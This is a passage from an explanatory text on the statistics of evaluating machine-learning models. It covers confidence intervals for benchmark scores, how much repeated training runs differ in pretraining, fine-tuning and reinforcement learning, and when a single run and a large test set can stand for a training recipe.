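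Corrections based on the test itself need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried a bootstrap that redraws whole groups, and with ten templates its intervals contained the right value 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, they did so 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories and never when they came from one, since a single repository gives no information about how much repositories differ. When Qiu instead estimated ρ from other data and widened the ordinary interval to match, the intervals contained the right value 93% to 98% of the time on both benchmarks. The correlation ρ was 0.74 for templates but only about 0.04 for repositories, so grouping can have a large effect or almost none. Qiu warns that ρ also depends on the model.

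Which groupings matter depends on what would change in a new test. Qiu sorted 500 mathematics problems by subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals contained the right value 58% of the time when each draw took problems from only some of these categories, and 99% of the time when every draw kept the same mix of categories. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) reports that model rankings vary substantially across the subjects of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. This variation matters much more for a claim about knowledge in general than for one about the particular subjects MMLU covers.

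### Several answers to each question

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. A later section covers the causes. For the standard error, the relevant point is that an average score then has two sources of variance. Let x be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and σ² the variance of its score on that question from one attempt to the next. If the model answers each question K times and the team averages the K scores, Miller's formula becomes

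$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

More attempts per question reduce only the last term. Miller's example assumes that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. Two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remainder comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it. A team that asks each question five times should therefore average the five scores for each question and compute the standard error from the 10,000 averages.

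Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. On a true-or-false test in the same example, a model at temperature zero would always give its more probable answer, which would triple Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the sum of both terms with one attempt at the normal setting, so the total variance would be no lower, and further attempts could no longer reduce it.

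If the team cares only about these 10,000 questions, it isn't drawing new ones, so Var(x) drops out and only the variation between attempts remains. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* found that the ordinary interval is valid for accuracy on similar questions but too wide for accuracy on a fixed benchmark. NIST also obtained narrower intervals for accuracy on similar questions with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, though this requires additional assumptions about the data.

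### Small test sets

The 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values approximately follow a normal distribution. The approximation can be poor when a test has few questions. If a model answers all 20 questions on a small test correctly, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has no width, as if the model were certain to have a true accuracy of 100%. If a model makes one, two or three mistakes on a test of 100 questions or more, the interval extends past 100%. This depends on the number of mistakes, so it can happen even on large tests when models do very well.

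Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often confidence intervals computed by several methods contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They contained it less often on smaller tests, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

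They recommend two alternatives for a single model's accuracy. The *Wilson interval* uses the same normal approximation in a different way. Instead of computing one standard error from the measured score, it includes every possible true accuracy θ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured score θ̂:

$$|\hat{\theta} - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

Solving for θ gives an interval that never extends past 0% or 100%. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. For 87 out of 100, it runs from 79.0% to 92.2%, compared with 80.4% to 93.6% for the normal interval. In the running example, with 8,700 out of 10,000, the two intervals differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point, so the choice makes no practical difference.

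The other alternative is a Bayesian *credible interval*, which starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. Updating on the results gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number right and 1 + the number wrong, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For 20 out of 20, this is 84% to 99.9%. Both methods take a line or two of code.

Bowyer and colleagues found larger problems with grouped questions and paired comparisons. On small tests, even Miller's clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow, and only Bayesian models that included the grouping or the pairing came close to 95% coverage. These comparisons somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because the simulated data came from the same distributions they assume. When the true accuracies came from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals for a single model were sometimes too wide,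 but they generally did at least as well as the normal ones. The Wilson interval's good results are more convincing because the simulations did not favour it in this way.

Bowyer and colleagues' simulations stop at 100 questions, so the "few hundred" in their paper's full title is a judgement. They deliberately give no cut-off, because the size at which the normal approximation becomes safe depends on the test. They agree with Miller that the approximation works for thousands of independent examples, so the disagreement is mainly about small tests. Small tests are common because expert questions are expensive. CUAD, a set of 510 annotated legal contracts, cost an estimated 2 million dollars, and the AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems.

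### What the precision covers

The team could make the error bar on model A's score as short as it liked by adding questions, but the bar would still apply only to that source of questions and those test conditions. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on selected questions from five benchmarks, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty. The overall rankings hardly changed, but the order of nearly tied models could depend on which questions were included. They want any lead under one point, which would include B's, to be supported by evidence that the order is stable.

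Test conditions other than the questions can also limit precision. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied models that carry out tasks through a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions. On a 0-to-1 scale of how reliably benchmarks rank models, they estimated that even infinitely many similar tasks would add at most 0.097. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from testing each model with only a few scaffolds, so adding tasks can't reduce it.

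Training is another such condition. Steinbach and colleagues trained three image classifiers on 20 splits of a dataset, each with 670 test images, and repeated this with six random seeds. With one seed, the accuracies varied between splits about as much as the binomial formula predicts. With all six seeds, they varied consistently more, because the formula has no term for differences between training runs. The interval of 0.1 to 1.1 points for B's lead therefore applies only to the two models the team trained, not to other runs of the same recipes.

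## How much repeated training runs differ

Training a model several times with the same recipe and comparing the results shows directly how much the runs differ. Researchers have done this with language models of up to 7 billion parameters trained from scratch, and with larger ones adapted from an existing model.

### Where the differences come from

The best-known source of variation between runs is the starting weights. Two runs that begin from different random weights end as different models. In fine-tuning, most weights come from an existing model and only newly added parts start at random.

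The order of the training data matters for a similar reason. The network learns from examples in small batches, and each batch changes the weights that the next one updates. The seed usually determines which examples share a batch and the order of the batches.

The training examples are also a sample. If the team had collected its data a month later, it would have had different examples and a somewhat different model. Run-to-run variance doesn't include this difference, because the data are part of the training recipe. The difference still matters for judging whether a method works on this kind of data and not just on one collection.

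Some training recipes add randomness on purpose. *Dropout* switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and *augmentation* alters the training examples at random, for instance by cropping or mirroring images. Both draw new random numbers throughout the run.

Rounding in the hardware can also make runs with identical seeds differ. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) report that their results changed with the model of graphics processor and the version of PyTorch, the software library they used. Networks with convolutional layers (a standard building block for images) gave identical results only after the team switched on a deterministic mode. Runs on one of their five tasks never matched exactly, so they trained that model 200 times with every seed fixed and measured the remaining variation.

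The last source of variation is the search for settings. Researchers usually try many values for the learning rate and other settings and keep the best. Chance affects which values they try and which one scores highest, so two teams that start from the same method can end up with different settings.

### Which source matters most

The 2021 paper, whose lead author also wrote *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, is the classic measurement of these sources. Its five tasks were:

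- sorting small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test images)
- judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST-2, about 900 test sentences)
- judging whether one piece of text implies another (RTE, about 250 test pairs)
- labelling every pixel of a photograph (PascalVOC, 729 test images)
- predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to certain immune-system molecules

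The models were small by current standards. The two language tasks used BERT, for example, and the last task used a network with a single hidden layer. For each source, Bouthillier and colleagues trained with 200 different seeds and held the seeds for the other sources fixed.

The sample of data was the largest source of variance. Starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, which means a standard deviation less than about 70% as large. Data order contributed about as much as starting weights.

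The variation from changing the data, the largest source, seems to be mostly test-set sampling error rather than a difference in what the models learned. The team drew training examples at random from the whole collection and tested on examples left out of the draw, so each repetition changed the test questions as well as the training data. On the three classification tasks, where each answer is right or wrong, the standard deviation between repetitions was close to what the binomial formula predicts for a test set of that size. Repeated runs that use the same training data and test questions won't show this variation, but they will show the effects of starting weights and data order.

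Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much results vary with the hyperparameter search by running 20 independent searches with each of three popular methods, allowing up to 200 trials per search and keeping all other seeds fixed. On average, the searches produced about as much variance as the starting weights did, so researchers who repeat a run with new starting weights but keep the settings from one search miss a similarly large source of variance. The variation between searches was also about as large as a typical improvement from one published record to the next on the same tasks.

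The variation from different sources of randomness doesn't simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), changing the starting weights, the data order or both, with five runs for each option. The standard deviation of the loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources had acted independently, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Earlier work supports the likely explanation that a small disturbance from any source is enough to send a run down a different path, and a second disturbance adds little. Researchers who vary only one random seed therefore still see most of the spread, while fixing one seed does little to make a result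 repeatable. Five runs measure a standard deviation only to within about a third, so these figures are too imprecise to tell which source is larger.

The five tasks in the 2021 study leave out the kind of training that takes the most computing power. Both language tasks started from the same copy of BERT, and only the final layer had random starting weights. The team didn't repeat BERT's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, because of the time and resources it would have taken.

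### Pretraining a language model ten times

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) did repeat this stage in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter design of Llama 2, each on 210 billion tokens. They used the same data in the same order for all ten, so only the starting weights differed. The table gives the finished models' scores in per cent.

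| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation between the ten runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, cloze format | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.12 |
| MMLU, standard format | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
| AGIEval | 2,546 | 23.4 | 0.93 |
| SIQA | 1,954 | 46.7 | 0.51 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.52 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 |
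| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |

The two smallest tests have by far the largest spreads, but size is not the only factor. The two MMLU rows use the same questions in different formats. In the standard format the model picks a letter from A to D, and in the cloze format the researchers check which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. The models had not yet learned to handle the standard format and scored at chance level on it, and their scores varied four times as much as in the cloze format.

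Madaan and colleagues note that the spread between runs is generally well below a single model's 95% interval. However, on five of their 14 tests, the spread (averaged over the course of training) was larger than one standard error. The next section discusses how much of the spread comes from the test questions.

They also scored the multiple-choice tests by the probability a model gave to an answer instead of by accuracy. The mean divided by the standard deviation is much higher for probabilities (1,641 against 199 on PIQA), and they suggest that such measures may be better for comparing models. This ratio is misleading because PIQA has two options, so guessing scores 0.5, and the trained models' average probability was only 0.517. Subtracting the chance level from the mean first gives a ratio of about 53 for probabilities and 70 for accuracy. On COPA, which has 100 questions, the ratio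 is higher for probabilities, at about 46 against 14. Probabilities seem to help most on small tests.

Differences between runs look much larger in Allen-Zhu (2025), *Physics of Language Models*, which trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for university research. Across eight seeds, scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 on BoolQ (a few thousand yes-or-no questions) and 1 to 3 on other standard tests. They varied by 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, two tests of retrieving information from a document. The differences were as large when the data order stayed fixed and only the starting weights changed.

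The two studies seem to disagree more than they do because one gives standard deviations and the other gives swings. In eight draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest are on average about 2.8 standard deviations apart. The standard deviations from the Llama runs would therefore suggest swings of about 1.1 points on PIQA, 1.5 on SIQA and 2.5 on ARC Challenge, which match those of the smaller models. Madaan and colleagues did not use LAMBADA, BoolQ or the retrieval tests, which varied most in the smaller models.

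The LAMBADA result must reflect differences between the models themselves, because the test set is too large for sampling error to explain it. The error bars in the Pythia paper imply that LAMBADA has between 5,000 and 7,000 passages. With that many, sampling error would produce a spread of at most about 2 points across eight models, even if the models' errors were unrelated.

Allen-Zhu concludes that only differences larger than these swings are meaningful, and that training at this scale can't distinguish most competing network designs. Allen-Zhu has an interest in this conclusion, because the paper proposes replacing such comparisons with artificial tasks. But the measurements don't depend on the proposal, and some designs did differ by more than the swings.

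Scores that combine many tests vary less between runs. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of ways to clean web pages for training, trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two versions of the data. On a combined score called Core, the means were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004. Every run on the better data beat every run on the other, so the seed did not change which version scored higher. The single runs in the paper's main table differ by 0.0140 and the averages by 0.0123, so the single runs overstated the gain by about 14%. As in the Pythia project, cost limited what the study could repeat, and the team measured the seed effect only for its smallest model.

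*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of its 3-billion-parameter baseline, which averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of tasks. On BLiMP, a grammar test with 67,000 sentence pairs, the same three models' scores differed by up to 1.6 points. Scores on a test of one narrow skill can vary more between runs than an average over several smaller tests, even if the test is very large.

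### Runs with loss spikes

Ten runs of one language model are too few to show how often pretraining goes badly wrong. To study stability on a larger scale, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia suite to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined both the starting weights and how the software shuffled documents before joining them into training sequences, so each seed produced different sequences.

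Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, including PIQA and ARC Challenge. Accuracy was similar across seeds at each model size, except for seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. They identified these exceptions by taking the four benchmarks on which all models beat chance and flagging any run that scored more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. The two flagged runs were also the only ones of the 50 with *loss spikes*, sudden jumps in the prediction error during training.

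The accuracy rule would be weak evidence on its own. Fifty runs on four tests give 200 scores, and the rule would flag four or five of these by chance if the scores were normally distributed. It can also miss real failures. If two runs out of ten fail equally badly on a test, they increase the standard deviation so much that each is only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean. The loss spikes are better evidence because they come from the training record and don't depend on any benchmark.

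Both outliers are of the suite's largest size, 410 million parameters. Larger models may be more prone to such failures, but two cases are too few to establish this, and the suite includes no models above that size.

Two runs of the same recipe can have nearly equal accuracy and still disagree on many individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how closely each run's answers agreed with those of seed 0, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On two science tests, ARC Easy and SciQ, kappa settled at about 0.5. If the team compared two runs of recipe A question by question, it would find disagreements too, as it did between A and B.

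### Fine-tuning, where one run in three collapsed

Fine-tuning can vary far more than training from scratch, even though every run starts from the same trained model, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos showed in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026). They taught several language models to reason in Greek, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for any one token. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices.

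One team spent several weeks comparing training datasets and interpreting the differences in score. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the added matrices and the order of the data. Three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question Greek test. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had interpreted, and they withdrew five conclusions. They calculated that confirming the largest difference, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs of each configuration, and confirming a 3.2-point difference would have taken about 40.

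Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the pattern looks like an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation. The run that scored 68.7 left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the others. It scored 35.6 on logic questions, against 56.2 and 54.0. The overall score seems to be a plain average of the mathematics, common sense and logic scores. If so, the lower logic score accounts for about 6.9 of the 7.5 points between the first run and the failed one.

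The logic score averages how often the model recognises true, false and undecidable statements, so it drops sharply when a model starts answering "unknown" where it used to answer "true". In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognised from 85% to 17%. The paper describes this as a shift in the model's default guess rather than a loss of ability. Other measurements hardly changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words.

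Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. The paper reports a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The estimated failure rate of one in three is even less certain, since one failure in three runs is compatible with any rate between about 1% and 91%. The model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, which may amplify the effect of the seed, but the paper does not establish whether it does. Only one accuracy difference held up, and it was based on 15 separately trained models.

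*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports similar variation in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. AI coding agents ran the training, with three seeds per agent, and the tests covered mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming. Most standard deviations were between one and three points, but one agent's was 5.6 points on mathematics and another's was 6.9 on programming. An agent may choose different settings each time, so these figures probably reflect both the seed and the search for settings.

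### Reinforcement learning, where averages held steady

Several studies from 2026 suggest that repeated runs differ much less when reinforcement learning is the last stage of training. In this stage, the model tries to solve problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem.

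In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), Shan, Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, three times with GRPO and three times with another method, VC-PPO. They tested each trained model on six mathematics benchmarks and averaged the scores of 16 answers per problem. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, according to *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025).

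| Benchmark | Three GRPO runs, accuracy in % | Range for GRPO, in points | Range for VC-PPO, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 26.5, 24.2, 24.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 22.9, 22.7, 21.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| AMC 2023 (40 problems) | 69.7, 69.1, 68.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Minerva (a few hundred) | 42.1, 44.2, 42.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| OlympiadBench (a few hundred) | 52.9, 53.1, 53.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
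| MATH500 (500 problems) | 87.2, 87.7, 87.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average of the six | 50.2, 50.2, 49.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The averages have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, but the AIME 2024 score changed by 2.3 points, equivalent to 11 of the 480 answers that each model gave. Random variation in the answers could produce a change that large even without retraining.

Shan and colleagues use these repeats to argue that their method, GenAC, is clearly better. GenAC scored 51.9, while VC-PPO averaged 50.9 and reached 51.2 in its best run. But they report only one run of GenAC. If its scores vary as much as VC-PPO's, chance alone would produce a gap of this size between one run and the average of three about one time in six. The evidence that GenAC beats GRPO, which averaged 50.0, is stronger.

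The paper also shows that final scores can be steady across runs even when a component of the training method varies. VC-PPO relies on a value model, which predicts from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. Shan and colleagues trained such value models with ten seeds at each of several sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the models' prediction errors varied sharply between seeds at every size.

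The difference between two methods also held steady in a second study. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, added a term to GRPO that rewards variety among correct solutions, and trained both versions with the same three seeds. They tested on six mathematics benchmarks, again including the small AIME and AMC sets, with 32 answers per problem. Across the three seeds, the average gain over GRPO was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points for one with 7 billion. In the main results for the smaller model, the gain ranged from 0.1 points on AIME 2025 to 5.9 on AMC 2023, so a reader who saw only one of these benchmarks could have concluded that the method had almost no effect or a large one. Fu and colleagues say that three seeds support repeatability but not strong claims of significance.

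Many papers on these methods still rely on one seed. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, trained their 7-billion-parameter model with seed 42 unless they state otherwise. Their four trained versions scored between 76.6 and 77.3 on MATH500, on a measure that combines success rates over up to 32 attempts. Shan and colleagues used a different measure, but when they retrained with the same recipe, their MATH500 scores varied by about as much as the scores of those four versions.

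It is unclear why the Greek fine-tune varied so much more than these models. One plausible reason is that the models trained by Shan and colleagues stayed closer to their common starting point, since they used a learning rate of 0.000001 and only 200 training steps, while Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a learning rate of 0.0002. The methods differ in other ways too, and no study here varied the learning rate to test this explanation.

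### Why averages are steadier, and when they fail

If m benchmark scores vary independently between runs, the standard deviation of their average is

$$SD_{average} = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m} SD_i^2}$$

The standard deviations for Shan and colleagues' GRPO runs on the six benchmarks range from about 0.15 points on OlympiadBench to 1.2 on AIME 2024. With these values, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.34 points for the average, close to the measured 0.40. Most of the average's steadiness therefore comes from ups and downs on different benchmarks cancelling out, so it does not show that the runs produced nearly identical models.

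Score differences between components stop cancelling out when a whole run fails or the score on one component collapses. The failed Greek run lost about 20 points on logic, too much for the other two subjects to offset. A standard deviation describes such cases badly because most runs score close together and a few score far below, rather than spreading evenly around the mean.

A handful of good runs is weak evidence that a recipe never fails. If one run in four failed, three clean runs in a row would still happen 42% of the time, and ten clean runs about 6% of the time. A single run is even weaker evidence. If recipe A's only run failed, B would look much better than it is, and readers could not tell from the two headline scores. They might be able to tell from a loss spike in the training record, or from a detail such as the share of answers in the wrong format.

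The conclusion of the team's comparison depends on which of these results applies. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of one run. If A and B varied as little as the ten Llama models did on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, two equally good recipes would almost never differ by 0.6 points. If their standard deviation were 0.4 points, as for the reinforcement-learning averages, they would differ by at least 0.6 points nearly 30% of the time.

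## When one run and a large test set can speak for a recipe

Researchers who can train a model only once sometimes defend the result by pointing to the size of their test set. This defence depends on two premises. The *precision premise* is that the test set is large enough to estimate the trained model's true accuracy precisely. The *stability premise* is that other runs of the recipe would produce models with nearly the same true accuracy. If both hold, one run gives a good estimate of the recipe's accuracy.

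Test-set size supports only the precision premise. More questions reduce only the error in measuring the one model that answered them. Let σ be the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs, which is the square root of the run-to-run variance. The standard error of a single-run result, as an estimate of the recipe's average, is then

$$SE_{recipe} = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

As the number of questions n grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and σ stays as it was.

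Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) come close to stating the argument in *Straight to Zero*. They compared ways of lowering the learning rate while training language models, and measured each model's loss on 1.1 billion tokens of held-out text. They reasoned that with so much text, "any significant run-to-run variance must arise during training". That is correct, but the size of that variance was still unknown, so they also repeated some runs, with results described below.

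The spread in scores between training runs need not shrink as the test set grows. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports results from three training seeds on each of several object-detection datasets. Across eight of them, the standard deviation between seeds averaged 28% of the mean score. The dataset with the most test images, 500, had one of the largest relative spreads, and the dataset with the fewest, 34, had the smallest. Three seeds give only a rough measure of spread, but if the test images had caused most of it, the smallest test set should have had a larger relative spread than the largest.

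### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested the stability premise on small image classifiers of a design called ResNet-9, which need little enough compute to be trained tens of thousands of times. The task was CIFAR-10, the photograph-sorting test described above. Jordan trained 60,000 networks at each of four lengths, measured in epochs (passes through the training data), and changed only the seed between runs of the same length.

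| Epochs | Standard deviation of the test score between runs, in points | Gap between the best and worst run, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best seeds scored above 95%. None of the 60,000 runs collapsed. Jordan found that the scores spanned 1.4 points, close to the roughly 1.3 points expected from 60,000 draws from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

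To see whether the lucky seeds had produced better models, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and scored every network on both. Networks that are truly better should do well on both halves. After short training, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. After 64 epochs, the quarter of the networks that scored best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points. Their lead on the half used to select them would be about 0.26 points, estimated by assuming roughly normal scores. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

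For a recipe this stable, training many times and keeping the best model wastes money. The best of 25 runs would score about 0.3 points above the average on the full test set, but its expected lead on new images would be only 0.01 to 0.02 points.

### Separating luck on the questions from real differences

Jordan attributes the result to *independent errors*. Some images are harder than others, but apart from that, a network's mistake on one image has almost no bearing on whether it gets another wrong. Of the 60,000 networks trained for 64 epochs, 36.2% classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors are independent, the share that gets both right should be the product, 21.97%. The actual share was 21.83%.

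Let ε with subscript i be the share of runs that get image i wrong. The result on that image, 1 for wrong and 0 for right, has a variance between runs of ε(1 − ε). If errors are independent, these variances add up, and the variance of the score is

$$V_{indep} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for 64 epochs, and Jordan measured 0.149. For four epochs it predicts 0.22, but Jordan measured 0.56.

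The excess over the prediction shows how much the models really differ. The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances between pairs of images. The covariances are positive on average when some networks do better than others across the board. Jordan proved that the excess, slightly rescaled, is an unbiased estimator of run-to-run variance. With V for the variance of the test score between runs, the estimator is

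$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V_{test} - V_{indep}\right)$$

For networks trained for four epochs, this gives a σ of 0.52 points, so nearly all of the spread in their scores came from real differences in quality. After 64 epochs, σ was 0.033 points, and the run-to-run variance was about a twentieth of the variance in test scores. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks of a larger design, ResNet-18, on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, and σ was 0.034 points.

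Estimating such a small σ takes many runs. By a rough calculation, even after 1,000 runs the ImageNet figure could be anywhere from zero to about 0.05 points. Five or ten runs could reveal instability as large as the four-epoch recipe's, but could not distinguish a σ of 0.03 from zero.

A few runs give a rough upper limit on σ, the standard deviation of true accuracy across runs, because the variance of measured scores is on average at least as large as the variance in true accuracy. The ten Llama models that Madaan and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of 0.12 points on HellaSwag. Their σ on questions like HellaSwag's was therefore probably below 0.12 points, and is unlikely to have exceeded 0.2 even allowing for the small number of runs.

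Runs that answer the same test questions face the same hard ones, so their scores vary less than scores on newly drawn questions would. If errors are independent, the spread between runs can't exceed the binomial standard error. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the spread was 0.15 points and the standard error was 0.23. In the Llama study, the spread exceeded the standard error on five of the 14 tests, which suggests that the models really differed there. But the Llama figures average over the whole course of training, including early stages that resemble Jordan's short runs, and ten runs give the standard deviation only to within about 25%.

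### A formula for two classes

For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan found a formula that gives the spread without repeated runs. It assumes *class-wise calibration*, which earlier researchers found to hold approximately for trained networks. For example, if each run labels film reviews as positive or negative, calibration means that among the reviews that 30% of runs label positive, 30% really are positive.

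The formula follows in a few steps. Take the reviews that a share q of runs call positive. A run errs on one of them if it answers "positive" and the truth is negative, which has probability q(1 − q), or the other way round, which has the same probability. The error rate on these reviews is therefore 2q(1 − q). For any single review, the share of runs that err is either q or 1 − q, so the variance of the right-or-wrong result is q(1 − q), exactly half the error rate. Averaging over all reviews and dividing by n gives the part of the variance that comes from luck on the questions. Adding the run-to-run variance gives

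$$\mathbb{E}[V_{test}] = \frac{err}{2n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2 \approx \frac{err}{2n}$$

where err is the recipe's average error rate and the approximation holds if σ is small. Jordan checked it on the 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. It explained 99.6% of the differences in variance between these tasks, and its errors were about a seventieth of those of the binomial formula, in mean squared terms. For k classes Jordan could prove only a lower limit, err/(nk). On CIFAR-10 that gives a standard deviation of 0.07 points, half the measured one.

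If the team's 10,000 questions all had yes-or-no answers, the formula would give recipe A, with its 13% error rate, a spread of about 0.25 points between runs, so a 0.3-point change after retraining may mean little. However, the approximation assumes stability, so it can't provide evidence for it.

### Recipes whose runs really differ

Jordan's experiments show that the stability premise can fail in fine-tuning as well as in short training. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and the larger BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same and has 1,725 test examples. BERT-base had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set but a σ of only 0.21. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of its spread came from real differences between runs, and its accuracy could vary by more than 15 points. Rerunning the fine-tuning and keeping the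 best model makes sense for BERT-large, but the 15% of BERT-base seeds that did best on the validation examples beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test examples.

σ thus differed tenfold between two versions of one model, even though the test sets were the same size. σ can't be inferred from the average score either. Jordan changed the CIFAR-10 recipe by removing either 80% of the training images or the augmentation. Both changes lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, but the recipe without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance between runs as the one with fewer images.

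More training data may not guarantee stable results either. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a study of Bayesian deep learning (methods that make a network estimate its own uncertainty), tracks the variance between runs as the training set grows. It treats any spike in that variance as a range of training-set sizes where a single run has become less reliable despite the extra data.

The choice of measurement matters too. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined *certified robustness*, the share of test inputs for which a mathematical proof guarantees that small changes won't alter the model's answer. Across ten seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8%, and the best and worst seeds were 83% apart. The correlation between results on two sets of test data was 96.3% on one dataset and 45.5% on another, both much higher than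 the 3.1% in Jordan's study. Because these correlations differed so much, the paper concludes that a seed's certified robustness on one test set can't be relied on to carry over to another.

### Shifted test data and underspecification

Jordan also scored the 1,000 ImageNet networks on other test sets. On ImageNet-V2, which other researchers built to match the original test set, σ was 0.071 points. On three deliberately different sets it was 0.179 (ObjectNet), 0.181 (ImageNet-R) and 0.257 (ImageNet-Sketch). With a σ of 0.257, a group of 50 runs will typically include two whose true accuracies on such images are more than a point apart. A network's accuracy on one of these sets barely predicted its accuracy on the others, except that accuracies on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images, were weakly correlated.

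D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, had described the same problem. A training pipeline is *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary choices such as the seed, rather than the data, determine which of these models training produces, and the models may behave differently on other data. Misleading training data, by contrast, would give every run the same defect.

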